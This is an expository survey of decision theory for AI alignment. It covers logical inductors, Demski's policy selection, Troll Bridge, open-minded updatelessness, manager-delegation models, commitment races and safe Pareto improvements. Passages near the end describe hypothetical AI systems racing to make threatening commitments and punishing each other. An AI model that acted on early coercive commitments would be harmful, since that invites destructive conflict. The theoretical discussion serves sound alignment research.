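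The tiling theorems also apply to a narrower kind of delegate than Total Trust does. The earlier and later selves in UDT 1.0 have the same utility and judge their actions by the same prior. Under Total Trust, the delegate can know far more than the principal, as long as the principal has the right beliefs about how the delegate's estimates relate to the truth. But Total Trust compares the delegate's choice only with fixed options, so it doesn't rule out that the principal would prefer an edited delegate. For example, the principal trusts the 0.8 forecaster about rain, but would still prefer to edit her so that she said 0.7.

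### When the prior is bad

An updateless agent relies heavily on its prior, which is a serious weakness when the agent is uncertain about computations. Demski and colleagues start from Garrabrant's market-like method, which uses an algorithm called a *logical inductor*. The algorithm improves its probabilities as it runs, but its early ones can be almost anything, so commitments based on them are close to arbitrary.

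They describe how a better theory should handle a variant of counterfactual mugging. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and you see some practice tosses before the one that counts. As before, the predictor asks for 10 on heads and may pay 100 on tails. Suppose that on tails the predictor considers only what you would have done on heads after the same practice tosses. An updateless agent should then use the tosses to estimate the coin's bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Suppose instead that the predictor pays with a probability equal to your chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen. The agent should then ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair. So an updateless agent can use new evidence much as an ordinary agent would, unless its payoff depends on what it would have done had the evidence been different.

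Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own computations in the same way, so that a poor prior does little harm once the agent has had time to think. They do not yet have a theorem for this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking rather than by looking.

Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now works mainly on agents that update on what they learn. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and tries to find the conditions under which one should trust the other.

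## A quick early computation that decides how later results are used

An updateless agent will act on its first beliefs about mathematics forever, even if they are poor, while an agent that always acts on its latest beliefs will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has worked out the digit. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed an agent between these two. It thinks briefly about a problem and uses its beliefs at that point to choose a program. It then thinks for much longer and lets the program turn its later beliefs into an action. The short computation is the principal, and the program is its delegate.

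### A market in mathematical statements

Demski's agent takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, a market-like algorithm in which a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as publishing a list of prices each day, which are its current probabilities. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems, and simulated traders try to profit by buying and selling shares before the proofs arrive.

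Suppose one sentence states that a certain program will output 0, another states that it will output 1, and a share in each costs $0.80. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.60 and will owe at most $1, because the program cannot output both. A logical inductor may make a mistake like this once, but if it did so for one program after another, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The definition of a logical inductor rules this out. Roughly, it requires that no trader can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, if the time the trader takes to compute its orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. So the two prices come to total at most about $1, often long before anyone runs the programs. For the same reason, "this distant digit of pi is a 7" ends up with a price near $0.10, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. If the price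 stayed at $0.30, a trader who sold a share for each new digit would make $0.20 per share on average.

The algorithm includes more traders each day and looks for prices at which their combined orders cancel out. Such prices may not exist for sentences about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence that means "my price today is below $0.50" is true at any price below $0.50, so traders want to buy it, and false at $0.50 or above, so they want to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so that somewhere near $0.50 they neither buy nor sell. An agent that must assign probabilities to its own choices needs a similar solution.

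Logical inductors also learn to trust their later beliefs more than their current ones, which is useful when a principal leaves a decision to a later stage. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the method "ultimately impractical".

### Choosing a program on day 19

Suppose the agent has time to run the market for $n$ days. It needs a rule $f$ that gives a much smaller number, $f(n)$. Demski suggests a logarithm. If $n$ is a million and $f$ is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, $f(n)$ is 19. The agent then follows four steps:

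1. Run the market for $f(n)$ days.
2. Use the prices on that day to estimate how well each of a set of programs would do, and choose the best. Each program takes the prices on day $n$ as its input and gives an action as its output.
3. Run the market on to day $n$.
4. Feed the day-$n$ prices to the chosen program and take the action it outputs.

Writing $m$ for $f(n)$, the choice in the second step is

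$$\text{best}_n = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_n} \mathbb{E}_m[\,U(x) \mid f(x) = m \text{ and } \text{policy}(x) = p\,],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_n$ is the set of programs and $U(x)$ is the agent's utility in decision problem number $x$. The formula has $x$ in place of $n$ because on day 19 the market may not yet trade in sentences that mention a number as large as a million. The agent instead estimates how a program would do in a problem about which it knows only that $f(x)$ is 19, which covers every $x$ from 524,288 to 1,048,575. This should do little harm, since the program can take the exact number into account later.

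One of the available programs takes whichever action has the highest expected utility on day $n$. An agent that chooses this program looks before deciding, as an ordinary agent does. So the early computation can leave the decision entirely to the later computation, and will do so if it expects that to give the best result.

On rare occasions, the agent explores by picking a program at random. Without exploration, it would never discover some of its mistakes. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and mistakenly believes that taking the $10 would cost it money. It would never take the $10, so it would never find out that it was wrong. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by proof about its own code can make this mistake without any bad luck. It takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. The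 proof is sound because a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.

The set of programs can grow, but only slowly. If it grew too fast, the program with the highest estimate would usually be one the agent had overestimated. A trader could correct this by betting against all the programs near the top of the list, but it needs enough time to find them.

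### A predictor slower than the agent

The benefits of choosing early are clearest in a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 in an open box. It also puts 1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then takes either the closed box or both.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the closed box** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
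| **Take both boxes** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In Gary Drescher's variant, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. Demski gives both logical inductors. The agent can run the market for $n$ days, while the predictor can run it for only $g(n)$ days, which is fewer than $n$ but many more than $f(n)$.

Suppose the agent first computes the predictor's output and then picks the best response to it. Taking both boxes gets the agent 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000 if the closed box is full, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both either way. The predictor is too slow to follow the agent's whole calculation, but its market will still learn that such an agent always takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent ends up with 1,000.

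An agent that uses policy selection chooses a program on day $f(n)$, before it can compute the predictor's output. The predictor has enough time to repeat this early calculation and see which program the agent chose. A program that takes only the closed box is worth 1,000,000, because the predictor will fill that box, while a program that takes both boxes is worth 1,000. The agent therefore commits to taking one box. It can still compute the predictor's output later, but that output no longer affects its choice.

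The best program depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor fills it whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 0.95, the agent does best to take one box just over 95% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $1{,}000{,}000p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to one-boxing, then an agent that takes one box with probability $p$ has an expected payoff of $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p)$, which is largest when the agent always takes one box.

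Agents that act on proofs have a similar problem. The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* and its comments discuss models in which the agent proves that taking one box would get it nothing, and finds no proof that doing so would get it the million. Taking both boxes is defensible in that case, because the agent's logic cannot establish that the predictor's logic is consistent. It is still worrying that the agent finds only the unfavourable proof.

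Participants in the forum discussion pointed out that the agent doesn't have to keep itself ignorant of the predictor's output. It may already have the output in memory, provided that it doesn't use it in choosing how to respond. Once it has chosen a program, it can apply the program to the output straight away. It is then in the same position as someone who plays Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, sees the million inside, and still doesn't take the 1,000. The agent gets the million because the predictor can work out its response without following a long calculation that includes the predictor's own output. A powerful agent therefore has a reason to make this decision as a weaker agent would, so that others can follow its reasoning. But ignoring the output is harder than not having it, because the agent needs some way to keep it from influencing the choice, and the predictor has to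 be able to tell that the agent has succeeded.

Sometimes an agent learns the crucial fact before it can choose a policy. Demski imagines someone who builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, and who runs it only after checking that its code will lead it to plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it chooses a policy before it can tell whether it exists, it will choose to plant them. But it might start with sensory data or facts about itself, and could then infer that it exists before choosing. Planting flowers would then seem only to make it worse off.

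### Logical coins and a blackmail letter

Policy selection also handles counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. If the digit is too hard to compute by day $f(n)$, the early prices give even and odd about equal probability, so the agent chooses a program that pays. By day $n$ the agent knows that the digit is even, and the program pays anyway. If the digit is easy enough to compute by day $f(n)$, the agent refuses to pay. With a slower-growing $f$, the agent would also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but it would have to choose its programs using less accurate beliefs.

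Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look out for such games at the very beginning and settle its response as soon as it noticed one. Demski replied that the agent's beliefs in the first few days would be too poor for it to recognize the games or decide what to do about them.

In *XOR blackmail*, an agent can lose by paying. Suppose a reliable predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost 1,000,000 to repair. It asks the agent for 1,000 by letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains this rule. An agent that decides after reading the letter may reason that if it pays, its house can't have termites, and that this news is well worth 1,000.

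The early computation compares the two policies before any letter arrives, when the chance of termites is 1%. An agent that would pay gets a letter whenever it has no termites, and expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990. An agent that would refuse gets a letter only when it has termites, and expects to lose 10,000. The policy doesn't affect the chance of termites, so the early computation chooses a program that refuses to pay.

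### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", because it works only if $f$ is right and there is no principled way to choose $f$. The agent must choose a program after its beliefs become sensible but before it learns things it would do better to ignore. There may be no such moment. If $f$ is the logarithm, the agent chooses after 19 days and then spends almost a million more learning things it can't use to reconsider.

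Other agents make the timing even harder. Demski expects games between two agents of this kind to go very differently if they had different $f$, and he notes that little is known about how such games turn out. If each agent tries to choose before the other, they are in a commitment race.

Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, so that the beliefs on day $f(f(n))$ would determine how to use the beliefs on day $f(n)$, which would determine how to use the beliefs on day $n$. With a million days and the same logarithm, the first choice would come on day 4. Martín Soto answered that extra stages better protect the agent from learning something too soon, but leave more of the decision to a very early stage whose beliefs are silly. Demski preferred to find out which facts people intuitively think one should be updateless about. An AI system that was too updateless might give up control to beings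 that people don't believe exist, while one that updated too readily might miss chances to cooperate.

A partial answer is that the right time to commit depends on the predictor, not the date. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a forum post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, gives an example with two bits. The agent receives 2 if a hidden bit is 1, but only if it would have paid 1 had the bit been 0. A second bit, which the agent can inspect for free, matches the hidden one 75% of the time. If the agent commits to paying without looking, it expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it looks first and is willing to pay only when the second bit is 1, it expects 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625.

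The agent should look at the second bit first, as long as the predictor keeps that bit at its actual value when imagining that the hidden bit is 0. If the predictor would also imagine a different second bit, the agent should choose its policy before looking. In general, the agent should use all the information that the predictor's hypothetical holds fixed and choose a policy for responding to the rest. The proof is the same as for Good's theorem, except that the agent chooses among policies instead of acts.

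The rule is difficult to apply to a digit of pi because it is unclear what a predictor holds fixed when it imagines that the digit is different. Suppose the digit is odd and the predictor asks what the agent would have done if it had been even. The traders in a logical inductor compute digits in many ways, some well hidden, and the predictor can alter only the computations it finds. If it misses most of them in one agent, that agent will still be nearly certain that the digit is odd, so it will agree to pay on an even digit because doing so seems to cost almost nothing. If the predictor finds and alters most of them in another agent, that agent will believe the digit is even and refuse. The first agent gets 100 and the second gets nothing, only because they compute the digit differently. The fairness assumption behind the tiling theorems rules out such rewards, so it is hard to fault policy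 selection for not settling what an agent should do about them.

### A weak agent in charge of a strong one

Garrabrant has argued that being updateless about coin tosses is easy, but being updateless about logic is hard because it means handing control to a more powerful agent that one does not understand. An agent that will learn only how some coins land is already as capable as it will ever be, so its later versions can follow its instructions blindly. But an agent that keeps learning mathematics becomes more capable than the version that made the plan.

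Garrabrant therefore treats this kind of updatelessness as a case of *robust delegation*, the problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to pursue its goals. *Embedded Agency* describes each as having all the power, the limited agent because it decides what the other will be like and the other because it is much more intelligent. If the agent's earlier and later selves are never to conflict, the same thing has to control both. Whatever is in control has to be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self has to keep using its greater ability to serve it.

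Policy selection solves this by having the early computation choose the program that determines how later results are used. It works best when that program is short and leaves most of the computation to the later market, such as one that compares two expected utilities. But the early computation could also choose a long program that ignores the market and forms beliefs in some other way, and the method does not ensure that such a program is easy to understand.

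The agent also cannot revise its choice of program. Demski suspects that a program chosen for a whole series of decisions would rarely have reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could use the later market to work out what the other program would do and then do the same. But he would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without conflicting with its earlier self, and he doubts that policy selection can provide one.

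### Troll Bridge

No choice of $f$ helps with *Troll Bridge*, a problem whose main results are due to Sam Eisenstat. In Demski's version, the agent can stay on its side of a river and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. But if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses because crossing is its best option is safe, yet an agent that uses policy selection seems bound to stop crossing, except when it explores.

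The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The agent can then reason about itself as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of X by day $f(n)$, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must be crossing either because its chosen program told it to or because it is exploring.
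3. With a proof that crossing gets 0, the agent would not have chosen a program that crosses, because staying gets 5.
4. So it is exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of X, then X is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof.

The agent is now certain that crossing would get it 0, so it stays where it is. As long as $f$ keeps growing, however slowly, the early stage will eventually find this proof.

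The forum post *Troll Bridge* describes a similar agent that may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. In another version, where crossing is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, the agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth in the explosion. By contrast, an agent that learned only from experience and began with enough confidence in the bridge would keep crossing.

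One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that knows it would cross only out of bad judgement has a good reason not to cross. But the agent has no other evidence that crossing is a bad idea. A chess player would make a similar mistake if they rejected a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, reasoning that only bad players give up their queens and a bad player would bungle the rest.

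It is less certain that the proof works for logical inductors. Paul Christiano doubted it, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's starting money tried to make the agent cross. Demski answered that the trader would be out of the market as soon as the proof appeared, at least if a sentence's price jumps to $1 once it is proved. He thought the argument might fail if prices took time to adjust to a proof. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and the post *Troll Bridge* leaves out the proof for logical inductors.

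### Letting the early stage learn

Soto's variant, *slow-learning policy selection*, fixes the program less firmly. A small, fast agent recommends policies for a large agent to follow far in the future. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly than the large one. If the small agent thinks it right to pay in counterfactual mugging, the large agent will keep paying long after it learns how the coin landed. The small agent may eventually change its mind, and the large agent will then stop paying.

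Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a repeated form of the game, in which the predictor returns every week and makes the same offer based on the same toss. With stakes of 10 and 100, an updateless agent that sees heads pays 10 a week forever, because its prior still gives tails a probability of 0.5. Demski expects that many readers who would pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week. Under a condition he calls *Eventual Learning*, the agent acts at time $t$ as an updateless agent would if its prior were the beliefs it held at some earlier time $s(t)$. This earlier time may lag far behind $t$ but must keep increasing without limit, so the agent eventually takes the toss into account and stops paying.

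Stopping is a mistake according to the original prior. If the agent will stop after $T$ weeks, the predictor pays it for only $T$ weeks on tails, and the plan is worth $45T$ before the toss. Paying for one more week would always add 45, ignoring any preference for having money sooner. Demski defends Eventual Learning on the grounds that the original prior may be bad. Suppose an agent initially gives probability 0.5 to living on Earth and 0.5 to living in a world of lizards who pay 100 to anyone whose policy is to refuse the predictor's offer on Earth. Paying is worth 0.5 × 45 = 22.5 by this prior, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. A fully updateless agent will therefore refuse on Earth, however much evidence it gathers that there are no lizards. Under Eventual Learning, the agent comes to disregard the lizards. It can then pay when the predictor tosses a new coin, provided that its prior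 lags far enough behind its current knowledge that it doesn't yet include the result.

The obvious objection is that an agent that expects to update has a reason to change itself so that it won't. Demski replies that this assumes the agent trusts its prior, and an agent that starts with a very broad prior has little reason to trust it. He argues that the usual verdicts about updateless agents assume the agent has somehow learned which problem it faces, which an updateless agent may never do. He does not claim that every rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning.

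Soto goes further and argues that it is impossible by definition to get both the benefits of information and the benefits of not responding to it, though some people hope for a method that does. An early stage is chaotic because it has updated on too little, but by a late stage the agent has updated on so much that it has lost its strategic advantage. To get the balance right in every case, the agent would have to know in advance which facts to update on. It could know that only by starting with a lucky prior or by thinking hard about the facts, which is already updating. He believes that any problem slow-learning policy selection cannot solve is unsolvable in principle.

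Another participant replied that the agent can eventually update on everything, as long as it settles how it will respond to others before it updates on what they do. This keeps its reasoning simple enough for them to follow. The description fits Agent Simulates Predictor well, since the agent ends up with the million and full knowledge of what the predictor did. The two-bit example is similar, because the agent knows which bit it can safely inspect first. But Soto's difficulty remains when the agent doesn't know which facts depend on its policy, because it must then decide what to postpone using only its early beliefs.

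### Committing to a program one knows only in part

Even in a simple formal model, many pairs of commitments cannot be ranked by how updateless they are. Let $S$ be the set of all facts that an agent might learn. To make an updateless commitment, the agent chooses a subset of these facts and commits to ignoring them when it acts. If $S$ contains three facts, there are eight possible commitments, from ignoring nothing to ignoring all three. One commitment is more updateless than another if it covers all the same facts and at least one more. Ignoring only the first fact is therefore neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the second.

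If $S$ is infinite, the agent cannot list what it will ignore, and has to commit to a program that accepts or rejects each fact as it comes up. An infinite $S$ has more subsets than there are programs, so most conceivable commitments have no program that describes them. The agent also doesn't know all of $S$, which contains facts it has never thought of. And it knows only some properties of the programs available to it. It may have worked out that a program accepts some facts and rejects others, without knowing what the program does with the rest.

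A program that rejects any message containing a particular word is easy to predict but crude. Another program might run a copy of the agent's reasoning on each fact to decide whether the agent should take that fact into account. This could be much wiser, but the agent cannot predict what the copy will decide. The copy might also be influenced by a fact the agent wanted to keep out, even if it never passes that fact on.

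The agent can study a program further before committing to it, but "this program accepts that fact" is also a fact the agent can learn, so it belongs to $S$, and learning it is already an update. At every step, the agent has to decide whether to commit to a program it may barely understand or keep examining it and risk learning something it wanted its choice not to depend on. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, the agent could check how a program would behave by running it on the predictor's actual output, but if it did this before choosing, it would be back to picking its best response.

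## Choosing a delegate to influence rivals, and the race to commit first

In Agent Simulates Predictor, choosing a program early helped because the predictor could see the choice and respond to it. Business rivals can influence each other in the same way. An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by appointing a manager who cares about something else, as long as the rival firm knows what the manager cares about.

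### A manager who is paid to sell

John Vickers published a model of this in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd published a similar one in 1987. Fanti, Gori and Sodini explain in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that the manager's pay in Vickers's model depends on both profit and the number of units sold. Fershtman and Judd used revenue instead of units sold.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $c$ per unit and choose their quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the same time. The price is $a - q_1 - q_2$. If $a - c = 1$, each unit earns a margin of $1 - q_1 - q_2$. An owner who runs firm 1 in person maximizes $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2)$ by producing $(1 - q_2)/2$. When both owners do this, each firm makes 1/3 of a unit at a margin of 1/3 and earns 1/9.

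Now let the first owner appoint a manager who receives a bonus of $b$ for each unit on top of a share in the profit. The manager acts as if each unit earned $b$ more than it does, and produces $(1 + b - q_2)/2$. Firm 2 sees the contract, expects more output from firm 1, and cuts its own. The quantities become $q_1 = (1 + 2b)/3$ and $q_2 = (1 - b)/3$, and firm 1's profit is

$$\frac{(1 - b)(1 + 2b)}{9}.$$

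This is largest when $b$ is 1/4. Firm 1 then makes 1/2 and earns 1/8, while firm 2 makes 1/4 and earns 1/16.

The bonus helps the owner only because it leads firm 2 to produce less. If firm 2 did not know about the bonus and went on making 1/3, the manager would make 11/24 and the owner would earn about 0.095, less than the 0.111 available without a manager. The owner also has to give up the power to override the manager. Once firm 2 has cut its output to 1/4, firm 1's most profitable output is 3/8, so an owner who could still override the manager would cut output from 1/2 to 3/8. If firm 2 expected that, it would ignore the manager and make 1/3.

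Firm 2 can appoint a manager as well. If the other firm's bonus is $b'$, an owner's best bonus is $(1 - b')/4$, so in equilibrium both owners choose 1/5. Each firm produces 2/5 at a margin of 1/5 and earns 2/25.

| | Firm 2's owner decides | Firm 2 appoints a manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's owner decides** | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| **Firm 1 appoints a manager** | 1/8, 1/16 | 2/25, 2/25 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner earns more by appointing a manager, whether the other owner doesn't (1/8 rather than 1/9) or does (2/25 rather than 1/16), yet both would earn more if neither did. Customers benefit when both appoint managers, since total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

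The result reverses if the firms sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Without managers, both firms charge 2/3 and each earns 0.444. Each owner wants the rival to expect a high price, because the rival will respond by raising its own. Each owner therefore penalizes its manager 1/11 for each unit sold, and both firms end up charging 8/11 and earning 0.463 each. Whether rivals are harmed when both commit in advance thus depends on how each responds to the other.

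Assuming that contracts are public is realistic in some countries, because many corporate governance codes require firms to disclose what they pay their managers. Assuming that owners can dictate the terms is less realistic. Fanti and colleagues let managers bargain over the bonus and find that owners may prefer not to delegate at all if managers have enough bargaining power. That can remove the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both owners delegate and end up worse off.

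### Racing to lock the wheel

Two owners who both appoint managers lose a little over a quarter of their profit, but two drivers in Chicken who both commit to going straight crash and get 0. Suppose each driver must decide whether to lock the wheel without knowing whether the other has. A driver who hasn't locked it will swerve, and if neither has, both swerve and get 4. Let $p$ be the probability that the other driver locks the wheel. Locking gives an average of $5(1-p)$ and waiting gives $4(1-p) + p$, so locking is better when $p$ is below 1/2. If each driver locks the wheel half the time, neither can gain by changing. They then crash in a quarter of their games and average 2.5 each, compared with the 4 each would get if neither locked the wheel.

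*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can happen to any agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. It describes them as bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat, however it came about, unless they expect that doing so will invite more threats. A concern for reputation usually keeps them from giving in when the stakes are low. When it doesn't, an agent that commits first can largely control an agent that commits later.

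An agent moves second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, whatever the clock time of each, and it can learn this just by thinking. A driver who works out that the other driver must have locked the wheel has the same reason to swerve as one who saw it happen. Thinking can therefore harm an agent in a way that Good's theorem leaves out, because the agent may discover a commitment that it will then give in to. An agent also can't pretend to have committed if others can follow its reasoning. So each agent has a reason to commit sooner, even though they would all do better if everyone thought for longer first.

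Hasty commitments can do harm even when both sides mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies, but with different ideas of what counts as bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get. Suppose they have 100 to divide, the first can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives 50 to each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 33 to the first and 67 to the second. If each insists on its share under its own rule, the demands add up to 117, so they fight and both get nothing.

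One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit arises before the agent is that intelligent. A second objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. But they sometimes do, particularly where there is no government, and a program that can edit its own code can bind itself far more firmly than a person can. Kokotajlo says he is not certain the problem is big. The argument depends on agents that give in to commitments they learn about, and on rivals that know this. An agent whose choices nobody can predict gains nothing by rushing to commit.

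### Leaving room for what one has not thought of

Agents that commit early would benefit from being able to correct their worst mistakes later. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and a co-author (2023) consider an agent that commits before it has thought of some possibility that matters. Their example is a version of Chicken in which a predictor works out how an agent called Alice will respond, then moves first. With the payoffs of ordinary Chicken, an updateless Alice commits to going straight whatever happens, because the predictor will then swerve.

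Then the predictor goes straight anyway. Alice had thought this was impossible, and she now thinks there may be "crazy" predictors who go straight whatever she does. They might enjoy collisions or be following a principle of fairness she has never heard of, so they need not be irrational. What should she do?

A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan and crashes. An *open-minded* one works out what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If that probability is $r$, going straight has an expected value of $5(1-r)$ and swerving has a value of 1, so Alice should swerve only if $r$ is above 0.8.

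She may therefore crash even with an open mind. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal probability, she will keep going straight as the predictor's car comes towards her. Seeing the car has made her aware of a new possibility, but she does not count it as evidence for that possibility, because an agent that did would always swerve, and every normal predictor would exploit it.

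An open-minded agent can still be exploited. Suppose that $r$ is 0.9. A normal predictor who knows this will go straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets 1, although the same predictor would have swerved for a closed-minded agent. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that refuses to reconsider whenever reconsidering would make it exploitable. If Alice were this kind of agent, she would go straight, even though her revised prior gives that an expected payoff of only 0.5, compared with 1 for swerving. They show that an agent cannot always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior, and they prefer to accept some exploitation.

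In the discussion of the post, Kokotajlo objected that agents would still race. If a crazy-looking commitment can change someone's prior, agents will race to make crazy-looking commitments. The authors replied that Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had been aware of everything from the start, so she is no worse off than a fully aware agent. Kokotajlo answered that the same is true of someone who gives in to ordinary threats, and that we call such a person exploitable.

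On these numbers, both seem to have a point. An ordinary agent gives in when it sees a locked wheel, whereas Alice gives in only if she thinks locked wheels should have been very common to begin with. A single rival will find it much harder to persuade her of that. How much harder depends entirely on how she sets her revised prior, which the post doesn't specify. If she reasons that many rivals would lock their wheels to influence agents like her, $r$ could easily rise above 0.8.

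Alice might also want to become closed-minded, because a predictor can simulate a fixed plan more easily than one that may change with new ideas, and a fixed plan may deter the predictor more effectively. The fairness assumption in the tiling theorems excludes this kind of situation.

### Would updateless agents avoid the race?

Soto argued in 2024 that updateless agents can still have trouble with commitment races, although some people expect very intelligent agents to avoid the problem by being updateless. If an updateless agent's prior gives a 90% chance that others will yield to a locked wheel, it expects a payoff of 4.5 from going straight whatever the other agent does. Two agents with such priors will crash, even though each followed the policy that was best according to its prior.

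Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it can still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that agents with different priors will choose differently which facts their actions should depend on. One driver may decide it is safe to respond to the other's move while the other decides it isn't. If both decide it isn't, they may crash.

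Another participant proposed a way to discourage bullies. If you learn that the other driver has locked the wheel, you go straight just often enough that they would have done better by cooperating. In Chicken, if you go straight slightly more than a fifth of the time, a driver who locks the wheel expects less than the 4 each would get if both swerved. Your own expected payoff against such a driver is slightly less than 0.8, compared with 1 if you always swerved, but if the policy works you will rarely meet one.

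This works well against a driver who is simply greedy, but less well when the two sides disagree about what is fair, as the two AI systems did over their 100. Each side then sees the other as the bully and punishes it. Soto also pointed out that a rival could commit to punishing anyone who punishes in this way, which would start the contest again one level up.

A third suggestion was that an agent be updateless about observations but update on the results of computations. The agent would then never judge that thinking had put it at a disadvantage, so it would have no reason to commit before thinking. It would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, a loss that the participant who made the suggestion was willing to accept. Soto doubted that all other agents would refrain from exploiting such an agent.

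Greater intelligence may not solve the problem by itself. Soto compares it to playing Go against a copy of yourself, where getting better doesn't help you win because your opponent gets better too. More intelligent agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a larger share, and nobody has shown that cooperation will improve faster. Soto doesn't conclude that disaster is likely. He suggests that agents may often be able to tell which subjects are safe to think about, and that people could teach an early AI system things they are already confident it is safe to know, such as safe Pareto improvements.

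### Fighting over something harmless

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. In Chicken, the drivers could agree to toss a coin for who goes straight, which would give each an average of 3. But a driver confident of getting 5 would see this as a loss, and a less confident driver would have a reason to pretend to expect 5. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that both sides can accept without first agreeing on how the game would otherwise go.

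In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide what to do, trusting its judgement more than the parliament's own. A commission can either demand the desert or refrain, and can do so with an army or without one. A country that has an army can invade one that doesn't, which pays 5 to the invader and −5 to the other. Having an army is therefore better whatever the other country does, and both commissions will raise one. That leaves this game:

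| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand with army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain with army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both sides demand, they fight a war. Without armies, the payoffs are the same except that two demands lead to a harmless standoff, worth 1 to each country. The parliaments therefore instruct their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat the standoff as though it were worth −3. Each commission now faces the same choice as before, with the same payoffs. If the commissions would have gone to war, they now end up in a standoff, and in every other case the countries get what they would have got anyway.

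The false payoff for the standoff is essential. If the commissions valued the standoff at its true worth of 1, each would do better by demanding, whatever the other did, so both would demand and get 1. A country whose commission would have won the desert would then get 1 instead of 2 and would have no reason to agree. A delegate with mistaken aims is again more useful to its principal than one with the right aims, but here it benefits both principals.

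Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about how delegates play. One is that they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions makes no difference to their play. The other is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale on which each player measures payoffs. Under these assumptions the change is a *safe Pareto improvement*, which means that no principal can end up worse off than under the original instructions. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. (If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.)

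Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to do this with programs that read each other. Each country's program plays the changed game if the other program has the matching instruction, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Neither country then gains by submitting a different program, as long as each would have got at least what it could guarantee itself if the commissions had played the original game.

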